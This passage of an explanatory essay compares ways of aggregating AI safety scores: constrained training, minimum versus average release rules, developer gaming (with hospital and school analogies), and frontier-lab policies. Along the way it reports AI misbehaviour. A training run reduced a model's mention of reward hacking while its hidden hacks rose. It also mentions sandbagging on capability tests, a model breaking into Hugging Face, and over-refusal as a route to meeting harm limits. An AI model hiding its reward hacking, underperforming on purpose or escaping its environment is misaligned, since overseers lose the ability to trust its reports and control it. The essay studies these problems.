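Safe RLHF met the limit of 0 by a wide margin, yet nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe. With the new penalty, less than a tenth were. On Alpaca-7B, the penalty raised the share of safe responses from 90.6% to 96.1%. The cost model that produced these figures was released with Safe RLHF and also guided the training, so the figures probably overstate the safety of both methods. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses as safe on a partly different set of prompts, but it also rated the new method as better.

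The same change solves the problem of Model G. Suppose training maximises the sum of the two safety scores minus λ times the amount by which each score falls below 0.4. Models E and F each get 1 − 0.4λ, as does any mixture of the two, while G gets 0.9. G therefore scores highest whenever λ is above 0.25. A fixed penalty is enough here because it applies only to shortfalls, like the gap in M1, so a surplus on one hazard can't cancel a shortfall on the other.

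Limits on failure rates prevent very safe responses from cancelling out harmful ones, but they still allow some harm. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) records each result as 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the limit becomes a maximum failure rate. With a limit of 0.1%, a model that answers a million dangerous requests can give a thousand harmful responses and stay within the limit. Neither the limit nor a count of failures takes into account how harmful those responses are.

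Other successors to Safe RLHF make the limit more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF can't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a version that guarantees with high confidence that the model will meet it. In terms of the earlier section on test error, this gives the benefit of the doubt to the public instead of the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method that restricts the whole distribution of costs instead of only its average. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its response.

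### A budget, a filter and a ranking

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared three ways of choosing responses that all relied on the same scores. They tested them on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, each with 16 responses that people had already labelled as safe or unsafe. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, estimated how risky each response was.

The ranking rule picks the response with the lowest estimated risk. The filter discards every response above a risk threshold and picks the most helpful of the rest. The budget rule may choose at random among several responses, with probabilities that maximise expected helpfulness while keeping expected risk within a budget. Another AI model rated how informative the safe responses were on a scale of 1 to 3.

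| Rule | Safe choices out of 440 | Reported unsafe rate | Quality of safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 436 | 15.7% | 1.989 |
| Filter, threshold 0.5 | 284 | 18.0% | 2.021 |
| Filter, threshold 0.1 | 392 | 10.9% | not reported |
| Budget of −2 | 419 | 15.5% | 2.107 |
| Budget of −5 | 436 | 1.1% | 2.005 |

The budgets are negative because the researchers measured risk on a logarithmic scale, relative to a refusal.

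Nguyen and Tran-Thanh write that the best filter made 338 safe choices, 81 fewer than the budget of −2. But their table lists 392 for the strictest filter, only 27 fewer than the budget of −2, and that filter also had a lower unsafe rate. The stricter budget of −5 had more safe choices and a lower unsafe rate than any filter.

A more serious problem is that the figures are inconsistent. If a rule always picks one response, its unsafe rate should match its number of safe choices. The filter with 284 safe choices should therefore have an unsafe rate of 35%, but the reported rate is 18%. The ranking rule's rate should be about 1%, but it is reported as 15.7%. The results suggest that a budget can do better than a filter, but they aren't consistent enough to show by how much.

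The budget rule's advantage comes from letting safe responses offset risky ones. Suppose one response is useful but has an estimated risk of 0.15, and the only alternative is a refusal with no risk. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 always refuses. A budget of 0.1 for average risk allows the useful response two thirds of the time, because two thirds of 0.15 is 0.1. This may be sensible for mildly risky medical questions, where a refusal can also do harm. It would be a poor rule for questions about weapons, because someone who asked three times would have a 96% chance of getting the response at least once.

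### When limits go wrong

Penalties can be unstable because the algorithm estimates harm rates from small, noisy batches while the model is changing. If a penalty rises too quickly, the model becomes overcautious, the penalty falls, and harmful responses return. Moskovitz and colleagues had to keep their penalties within a fixed range. They also found that penalties could stay high for too long after the model had met the target. Something similar may have happened to Safe RLHF in the comparison by Peng and colleagues, since the model lost helpfulness although its average cost was far below the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead.

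Training with several penalties can also distort their relative sizes. Girgis and colleagues studied GRPO, a popular training method that generates several responses to the same prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations it is above or below the group's average. If the algorithm adds up the reward and penalties before this step, each harm's influence depends on its penalty times its standard deviation. Suppose one harm occurs in half the responses and has a penalty of 0.2, while another occurs in 1% and has a penalty of 0.4. Their standard deviations are about 0.5 and 0.1, so the rare harm has twice the penalty but less than half the influence.

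The proposed solution is to standardise the reward and each harm separately before applying the penalties. In a simple grid game, a driving simulation and a set of mathematical problems, this kept models closer to their limits without making them worse at the task. None of these experiments tested whether a model would help someone do harm.

Sometimes no model can meet all the limits. Suppose the current model can't reliably tell dangerous questions from harmless ones that sound similar, and at best it answers 5% of the dangerous ones and refuses 5% of the harmless ones. If the company sets both limits at 1%, both penalties rise in every round and eventually outweigh everything else the company wants from the model. Peng and colleagues cap their penalty to keep it from growing too fast. But if ordinary Lagrange penalties reach their caps and stay there, training again follows a fixed weighted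 sum, and its weights are caps that nobody chose for that purpose. A release rule can block a model that misses its minimums, but training always produces some model, so the company has to check whether that model met the limits.

The easiest way to meet a limit on harmful responses is to refuse more requests. Safe RLHF maximizes helpfulness but sets no minimum for it, so if the limit on harm is very strict, the best model that meets that limit may refuse nearly everything. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested their budget rule for this problem with 50 ordinary requests and 50 on sensitive subjects such as medication and taxes. The rule refused three of the 100, while the filter and a rule that ignored safety refused none. That is a small increase, but the test was also small, and few of the available responses were risky.

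A minimum for answering harmless requests can prevent this in training, as it can in a release rule. The company then needs something else to optimise. One option, based on the approach of Moskovitz and colleagues, is to change the original model as little as possible while meeting every minimum.

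## How developers respond to each rule and game it

Besides training the model, a developer can raise a safety score by paying for better filters, more red-teaming or cleaner training data. A developer that knows the release rule will tend to spend on whatever the rule rewards most.

### Three hazards and a fixed budget

Suppose a model scores 0.70, 0.70 and 0.40 on three hazards, and the minimum for each is 0.80. Raising a score by 0.10 costs one unit of money on the first hazard, two on the second and five on the third. The developer has ten units to spend.

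| The developer's aim | First hazard | Second hazard | Third hazard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | |
| Highest equal-weight average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 10 |
| Release with one failure allowed (k = 2) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Release under the any-failure rule (k = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 23 |

A developer that wants the highest average first raises the scores that take the least effort to improve. It uses three units to raise the first hazard's score to 1.00 and six to raise the second to 1.00, which leaves one unit for the third. The average rises from 0.60 to 0.81, enough to meet a pass mark of 0.80, although the worst score has barely moved.

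With k = 2, the developer spends three units on the two easy hazards and leaves the third at 0.40. It can put the other seven units into making the product more attractive.

The any-failure rule requires 23 units, 20 of them for the third hazard. The developer can find another 13 units or wait. If it gets ten new units for each model and keeps its earlier progress, its third model will pass. It also has a reason to argue that the third hazard's minimum should be lowered to about 0.54, the score it could reach after meeting the minimums for the first two.

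The averaging developer may have spent its money well. If a point on each hazard prevents the same amount of harm, it gained 62 points with its ten units, while spending everything on the third hazard would have gained only 20. The result is bad only if the weights understate the harm from the third hazard. The developer spends first on the hazard where a point has the most weight relative to its cost. It would spend its first unit on the third hazard only if that hazard had more than five times the weight of the first and more than two and a half times the weight of the second.

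A mean that penalizes low scores may not change much either. With the geometric mean, the best use of the ten units is the same as with the ordinary average. With the harmonic mean, the developer would aim for scores of about 1.00, 0.79 and 0.50. Only a developer judged by its lowest score would spend the whole budget on the third hazard, raising that score to 0.60.

Averaging therefore encourages developers to work on the scores that are easiest to raise. It also gives them a reason to favour easy tests, or to split a hazard they handle well into several tests. Minimums encourage them to work on scores just below the line and to stop once those scores are just above it. If the rule allows a failure, a developer can neglect the hazard that would take the most work to reduce. People whose jobs depend on targets have done much the same things.

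### Pupils near the proficiency line

Under the No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law, a school's standing depended largely on how many pupils reached a proficiency mark in reading and mathematics. A school got full credit for a pupil who moved from just below the mark to just above it, but usually none for a pupil who improved a great deal and stayed below it. Teachers with limited time therefore had a reason to help pupils close to the mark and give up on those far below it.

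In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago's public schools after the law took effect in 2002 and after a similar school district reform in 1996. Both times, scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the achievement range but not among the weakest. The proficiency mark was also stricter in some grades and years than in others, which helped them check whether the mark itself was responsible. Their results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near the current mark. Test scores can't show directly what teachers did in class, but the same pattern after two separate reforms is hard to explain otherwise.

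A school could give up on its weakest pupils because it got credit for each pupil who passed. If a regulator judged an AI company by the share of languages in which its model was safe enough, the company would likewise work on the languages that were close to passing and neglect the worst. This wouldn't work under the any-failure rule (k = 1), because a developer that gave up on its worst hazard would never release the model. The Chicago results are therefore evidence against rules that allow some failures, but are less informative about the any-failure rule.

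### Hospital targets in England

From 2001, England's Department of Health gave zero to three stars to each National Health Service trust, an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, divided into a few key targets and a wider scorecard. Trusts that failed key targets could get zero stars, and their chief executives could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared the reported results with evidence from audits, inspections and patient surveys.

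From 1996, ambulance trusts had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some still managed only 40%. After it became a key target for the star ratings, even the worst trust managed nearly 70% by the end of 2002–03. The minimum raised the worst trusts' performance much more once missing it had consequences.

Ambulance trusts aimed to meet the 75% target but not exceed it. This led to bunching, in which results crowd together at the threshold. Some of the bunching came from altered records. Inspectors found that a third of trusts had "corrected" their response times. The number of responses normally declines gradually as response times get longer, but some of the records had a spike at eight minutes, apparently because staff had recorded responses of between eight and nine minutes as taking less than eight. The share of emergency calls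 classed as life-threatening also varied between trusts, from under 10% to over 50%.

AI developers have similar room to decide what counts. For example, OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct answers on a biology test. It also published the score without that change, so readers could judge the choice.

Emergency departments had a target of admitting patients, or treating and discharging them, within four hours. The official share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. But in a survey for 2004–05, 77% of patients said they had spent less than four hours there, while the official figure was 96%. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so part of the improvement was probably real.

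A comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom supports this. In March 2003, almost no patients waiting for a planned hospital admission in England had waited more than a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. Bevan and Hood concluded that they couldn't tell how much of the reported progress was genuine. An account of Bevan's research by his university, LSE, quotes Nicholas Timmins, who had no doubt that the targets worked and that waiting times fell sharply.

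The worst harm in Bevan and Hood's account came from neglecting work that no target covered. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their vision as a result. Another study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its intensive care.

### Work that no test covers

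The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a theory of this kind of neglect in 1991. As Bevan and Hood summarise it, when targets leave out important parts of a job, neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent serious distortion.

In a simplified version of the theory, suppose an AI company's ten safety staff divide their time between a hazard with a test and an equally serious hazard without one. The safety gained on each hazard is the square root of the number of people working on it, so each extra person adds less. The company would care equally about both hazards if there were no test, but the test brings an extra reward for work on the first, such as permission to release a model or good publicity.

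| Company's reward for progress on the tested hazard, relative to the other | Staff on tested hazard | Staff on untested hazard | Tested safety | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Double | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| Triple | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

As the reward grows, the measured result improves while total safety gets worse. However, the number of staff is fixed in this example. If doubling the reward led the company to employ 12 people instead of ten, with the same four-to-one split, total safety would rise to 4.65. A test can therefore be worthwhile even if it draws people away from other hazards, provided it brings in enough new effort. The English ambulance results suggest that this can happen.

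Businesses seem to recognise the danger. According to VoxEU, a site for economists' commentary, it is ironic that supporters of test-based rewards for schools cited business practice while economists were trying to explain why firms rarely tie pay to objective measures.

Neither averages nor minimums count untested hazards, so both encourage developers to focus on tested ones. Under an average, every extra point on a tested hazard earns credit, so this incentive never ends. Under a minimum, developers earn no further credit once the model has passed by a safe margin, so they can turn to other work. Until then, the pressure to focus on tested hazards may be much stronger than under an average, because a single missing point can hold up the release.

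### Picking the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks AI models by asking people to choose between two anonymous responses. It measures preference, not safety, but companies care a great deal about their rank, so it offers good evidence of how developers respond to a public score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on two million of these comparisons with an audit of 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

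"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each get a score with a random error whose standard deviation is five points, the best score will be about ten points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so the best score partly reflects a better model, but it will still usually be too high. A new test of the chosen variant would give a fairer result.

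The same tactic works against minimums. In the earlier example with ten noisy tests, the unsafe model passed under the any-failure rule about 6% of the time. If a company tested 27 variants with the same flaw, at least one would pass all ten tests about 80% of the time.

Companies also gain from seeing the test questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In a controlled experiment, when they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on known jailbreaks could raise a safety score in the same way. That would protect users against those jailbreaks, but the score would overstate how well the model resists new ones.

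A company can also submit one version and sell another. Singh and colleagues note that the Arena had no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public. English hospitals similarly brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waiting times.

### Scores that rise with general ability

Some safety scores can improve without any work on safety. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because they believe common myths. A model with more factual knowledge can score higher on it without being any less prone to deceive. Recognising that a question only sounds dangerous also takes some understanding of language.

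Under an average, gains from general ability can hide a decline elsewhere. Suppose two of five equally weighted tests depend mostly on general ability, and a larger model gains ten points on both. The average rises by four points, enough to offset a 20-point drop in the biological weapons score. Under the any-failure rule, the gains can't offset the drop. The developer may still meet the minimums on those two tests without any safety work, but that does no harm by itself, because users benefit from more accurate answers whatever the cause.

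An evaluator can check whether a safety test mostly measures general ability by comparing models of similar general ability. If their safety scores hardly differ, the test adds little to what a general ability test would show. Tests of dangerous ability have a different problem, because a model could deliberately underperform on them.

### Training that hid the shortcuts

A developer can train a model to game a test without meaning to. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which Google analysed a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

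| | Result over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Words about reward hacking in the model's reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in its solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that it did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80.

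An evaluator who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Suppose a safety score is the percentage of runs in which the model doesn't talk about shortcuts, and such talk falls by 61%, from 30% of runs to about 12%. The score rises from 70 to about 88, which passes a minimum of 80 and would also raise an average, so neither rule would detect the problem.

In a similar run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This comparison is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although it comes from only two runs. It is also a reason for a company to keep at least one measure of cheating out of training, so that the measure can still reveal a problem.

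### Remedies for each fault

Evaluators and researchers have proposed remedies for most of these faults, but few have measured how well they work.

| Fault | Remedy | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning the costliest hazard | Any-failure rule, or a veto for that hazard | Follows from the rule, but may delay release |
| Publishing only the best variant | Publish all scores and limit the number of variants | Calculation only |
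| Training on the test | Private tests with new prompts | Arena results show the size of the fault, not how well the remedy works |
| Stopping just above the minimum | Undisclosed minimums, or credit for margin | None measured |
| Altering data or test conditions | Random audits | Audits of English hospitals found errors; their deterrent effect is unknown |
| Neglecting untested hazards | Inspections and a changing choice of hazards | Theory and individual cases |
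| Hiding behaviour that training penalises | Keep a measure out of training | One comparison run at Google |

Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each company to testing perhaps three variants at a time and never letting it withdraw a score. With three equally good variants and the same five-point error, the best score would be about four points too high on average instead of ten. If the leaderboard published all three, readers could also see how much they varied. A company could get around the limit by running several batches, so publishing every score matters more.

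When a tester sends private test prompts to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to record them. Unless an agreement prevents the developer from storing or using the prompts, the test may be private only the first time it is used. Testers can avoid this by writing new prompts for every model, but the new test may be easier or harder than the last, so a score of 80 may not mean the same thing on both.

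Bevan and Hood propose making targets less predictable. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are working or what speed triggers them. The procedure would be public from the start, but the details would be disclosed only afterwards. If a minimum could fall anywhere between 0.75 and 0.85 with equal probability, a developer with a score of 0.80 would have an even chance of passing. On the first hazard in the budget example, the developer could be sure of passing by spending another half a unit to reach 0.85. On the third, reaching 0.85 would take 2.5 units on top of the 20 already spent.

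Keeping the minimums secret works only if someone other than the developer judges the model, because a company that judges its own model knows the minimums. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to object to a lax standard before a release. Noisy tests already give developers some of the same incentive to score well above the minimums, because a model whose true scores are exactly at the minimums will almost always fail at least one of many tests. More precise tests reduce false blocks and false releases, but they also make it less risky for a developer to aim just above the minimums.

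A rule that gives credit for margin can base it on the total margin or on the smallest one. Suppose the developer in the budget example has 25 units, so that two are left after it meets every minimum. If credit depends on the total margin, the developer will use both units on the first hazard and raise that score to 1.00. If credit depends on the smallest margin, the developer will raise all three scores to 0.825. Either way, credit should start only after the model has met every minimum. Otherwise, high scores on one hazard will again make up for failures on another, which the minimums were meant to prevent.

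Such credit can backfire if the evaluator bases next year's minimums on this year's scores. Soviet planners set factory targets this way, and a sensible director would beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%, fearing a much harder plan the next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bevan and Hood note that basing targets on past performance reduces bunching but strengthens the ratchet effect, while setting the same target for everyone does the opposite. A regulator could limit both problems by announcing a schedule of rising minimums several years ahead, though it would have to guess how quickly safeguards will improve.

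Random audits can expose false or selective reporting. In 2002, the UK's Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19, including deliberate misreporting at three. An outsider could audit an AI company by repeating a random selection of its tests on the publicly released version of its model. If the company has falsified three of 50 results, repeating five tests gives a 28% chance of including at least one of the three, and repeating 15 gives a 67% chance. Assuming a repeated test always exposes a falsified result, an audit of five tests would make cheating a loss on average only if the penalty were more than about 3.6 times what the company gains by cheating.

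An evaluator can reduce neglect by not saying in advance which hazards it will test. In the example with ten staff, if each hazard had the same chance of being tested and earned the same reward, the company would go back to dividing its staff equally. But this helps only with hazards that someone can test for. For the rest, Bevan and Hood recommend in-person visits. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors get a useful tip-off from a member of staff on nearly every visit.

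## Rules now used for AI releases and ratings

Release policies for AI models mostly rely on minimums, and public ratings mostly rely on averages. Few follow either rule exactly, because the policies leave a lot to judgement and some ratings show separate results next to the average.

### Two conditions in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as help with weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, to help show that they comply. Under Measures 4.1 and 4.2, a company that signs may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges both each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable.

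The first condition is an any-failure rule. If one risk is unacceptable, the company has to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risks again. The second condition adds a judgement about the total. If the company could measure each risk rⱼ in the same units, with a limit dⱼ for each and a limit D for the total, the two conditions would be

r₁ ≤ d₁, …, rₙ ≤ dₙ, and r₁ + … + rₙ ≤ D.

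The limit on the total, D, matters only if it is smaller than the sum of the separate limits. Suppose ten risks each have a limit of 1 and D is 6. Model C, which had 0.9 on all ten risks, meets every separate limit, but its total is 9.0, so the company now blocks it. Model D's total is only 2.0, but the company still blocks it because one of its risks is 1.1. Adding a limit on the total can only make the rule stricter, because a model must still meet every separate limit.

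Setting a separate limit for each risk can also allow more total risk than a company intended. If it accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from each of four independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 in 250 per year. To keep the overall chance at 1 in 1,000, it would have to limit each risk to about 1 in 4,000, or allow one risk to be larger only when the others are smaller.

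But the Code doesn't require companies to express risks as numbers that can be added. Under Measure 3.4, a company may describe a risk with a probability and an amount of damage, or with a label such as "moderate" or "critical". With labels alone, no calculation can establish whether four moderate risks are acceptable together. The Code lets each company choose its method, but the company must describe and justify it. Before putting a model on the market, the company must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and when that explanation would no longer hold.

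For the separate limits, the company defines tiers for each risk, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A company may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

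The Code also requires a safety margin for each decision, in case the model's abilities improve after the assessment, the tests missed some of what it can do, or someone gets around its safeguards. For example, if a company's limit is 1% and its estimates could be too low by a factor of two, it should accept an estimate of at most 0.5%. The margin must be appropriate to the risk, but the Code doesn't specify its size.

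### OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The company says its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. The new framework covers the Code's four named risks and any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework is designed for much larger harms, starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

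When OpenAI decides whether to accept the remaining risk, it reviews the tiers for each category and adds safety margins. Its account of this step doesn't include a method for judging the four categories together. The "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" that OpenAI mentions is about whether a model has reached a threshold, not whether several acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable total.

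Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control each have three tiers. A model is in the second weapons tier if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids the drift caused by comparing each new model with the last one.

The highest cyber tier has the same definition as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. Testers have to decide what counts as a "hardened" system and how many such systems are "many", even though OpenAI calls its cyber thresholds measurable. Two careful testers could assign different tiers based on the same test results.

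OpenAI gives no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, for example when people use a model to run influence campaigns. That may be right, but without tiers, a model can't fail on this risk before release, so the any-failure rule covers only the other three risks. The published framework summarizes the one OpenAI uses for the Code, and the full version may contain more detail.

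### High ability with weak safeguards

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must add safeguards but can usually still release it. OpenAI holds a model back only if the remaining risk is too high.

| | Safeguards good enough for that ability | Safeguards not good enough for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability below the threshold | Release | Release |
| Ability at or above the threshold | Release | Hold back |

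Within one hazard, a model fails only if it is both capable enough to be dangerous and has weak safeguards. This is the same all-failures rule that suited FAR.AI's two cutoffs for help with chemistry. Across hazards, a model fails overall if it fails on any one of them.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out Critical ability in GPT-6 Astra. Without waiting for proof, it tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and testing. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and later released the model with stronger safeguards.

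Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests that approximate dangerous abilities. A low score on some of these tests can help rule out that the model has reached a capability threshold. A high score doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI then looks at evidence that takes longer to gather, such as expert red-teaming. It also treats any single measurement of ability as a lower bound, because the same model may perform better with better tools or prompts.

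A company that underestimates a model's ability may never apply the safeguards that the model needs. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a capability test misses one dangerous model in ten, nobody checks whether that model's safeguards are good enough, however carefully the company checks the other nine.

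OpenAI responded by depending less on that judgement. It now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on a model at least as capable as Sol, which takes about 20% more computing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they halt the process that caused it. This is an any-failure rule applied to a process instead of a model, and it protects the public when staff are unsure. A false alarm loses OpenAI some training time, but a second break-in would do much more harm.

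### How good the safeguards have to be

The decision about safeguards depends more on judgement than the decision about ability does. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two reports, one on whether a model has crossed a threshold and one on how well its safeguards work. The company's safety advisory group reads both, assesses the remaining risk and advises the leadership.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, objects that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards have to provide. This is a serious objection because an ability threshold determines when the company should act, but without a minimum for the safeguards, almost any improvement could count as enough. The critique also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities, and Astra later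 made that response necessary.

OpenAI has since decided to replace the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. Constantin reports that most of the existing text dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI no longer thinks the text fits the systems it is building. A vice-president told reporters that the company's requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see", which suggests that thresholds will remain part of the approach.

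It is also moving towards *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft will be difficult, because new abilities add complications.

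A safety case still requires a choice of rule. Its main claim might be that a model is safe enough to release, supported by one claim for each hazard. If the main claim depends on all of them, it fails when any one is unsupported, as under the any-failure rule. The claim for a hazard can rest on alternatives, for example that the model either lacks the ability to help attackers or has safeguards that stop them. A safety case can also include a separate claim about the total risk, which would let outsiders examine the overall judgement in the EU Code.

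Writing the argument down also shows how doubt accumulates. If the main claim depends on five independent claims and the company is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 77% sure that all five are true. A panel that forms a general impression from five reassuring reports could easily feel surer than that.

The evidence a company needs also changes as a model moves towards release. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI divides its protections into three stages. During research, it contains models in isolated environments. For internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely. For public release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment. In the first stage, a model's tendency to break out of its environment matters much more than a failure to resist jailbreaks, because no outsider can send it a prompt.

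### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the critics

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both grew out of the idea that models with more dangerous abilities should have stronger protections. Both appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies. The institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework that includes commitments to outside audits. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models.

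The institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and that Google DeepMind make its thresholds measurable. It also finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the safety advisory group.

A company can set precise minimums, count a model's failures against them, and still release the model if it has no procedure linking those failures to the release decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies xAI and Magic as unusual among AI developers for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. But the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment.

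The change in what happens after a failure is more worrying. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". If a company may go ahead with a model because a rival has gone ahead with a similar one, two companies that each exceed a limit can each cite the other as a reason to proceed. Missing the minimum then no longer stops either company, even though it is still in their policies.

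The companies have an argument for some flexibility, because nobody can foresee every test result and a fixed rule can force a bad decision when a test turns out to be broken. The advisory group might know that a benchmark's scorer is too harsh, or that a jailbreak that worked last week no longer does. But a company could let the group block a model that meets every minimum, while requiring a new test, and not just a persuasive argument, before releasing one that misses a minimum. Flexibility doesn't always favour release. In August, OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than its evidence required. Critics argue that nothing in the published policies ensures that flexibility will be used this way.

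### AILuminate's two sets of grades

Ratings can summarise more freely because they don't have to end in a yes or no. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes AILuminate, which gives each chatbot an overall grade and a separate grade for each of twelve hazards, including weapons, self-harm, hate and privacy. Automated evaluators judge which responses break its rules.

| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
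|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% |
| Very Good | less than half the reference system's |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times the reference system's |
| Poor | more than three times the reference system's |

The reference is a composite of the two best-performing models with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Only the top grade has an absolute limit.

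MLCommons bases both kinds of grade on the percentage of responses that break the rules. This implies that the overall grade is an average that weights each hazard by its share of the test prompts. The scale itself doesn't adjust for severity, so a defamatory answer would count as much as one that helps someone build a weapon.

Suppose each hazard has the same number of prompts and the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its answers on each hazard. A chatbot that breaks them in 11.9% of its answers about weapons, and never on the other eleven hazards, has an overall rate of 0.99%. Its overall grade would be Very Good, although it gives nearly six times as many bad answers about weapons as the reference system does. Its weapons grade would be Poor, so publishing the separate hazard grades is useful, but only to readers who look beyond the overall grade.

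In the published results for version 1.0, which covers models from 2024, none of the 15 systems got Excellent, four got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Two of the systems graded Good were Mistral models with a filter on their output, and the same models got Fair without it. The rating therefore applies to the whole system, and no longer applies if a buyer removes the filter.

MLCommons acknowledges that its test uses single artificial prompts in English from users with little expertise, so it doesn't cover long conversations or skilled attackers. A Good grade means only that a model's risk is about as low as that of comparable available models. The grade helps people choose between chatbots, but it can't establish that any of them is safe enough to release.

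HELM Safety, the source of the five-test comparison of GPT-5, Grok-4 and four other models, also ranks models by their mean score and shows their score on each test.

### An average of grades for companies

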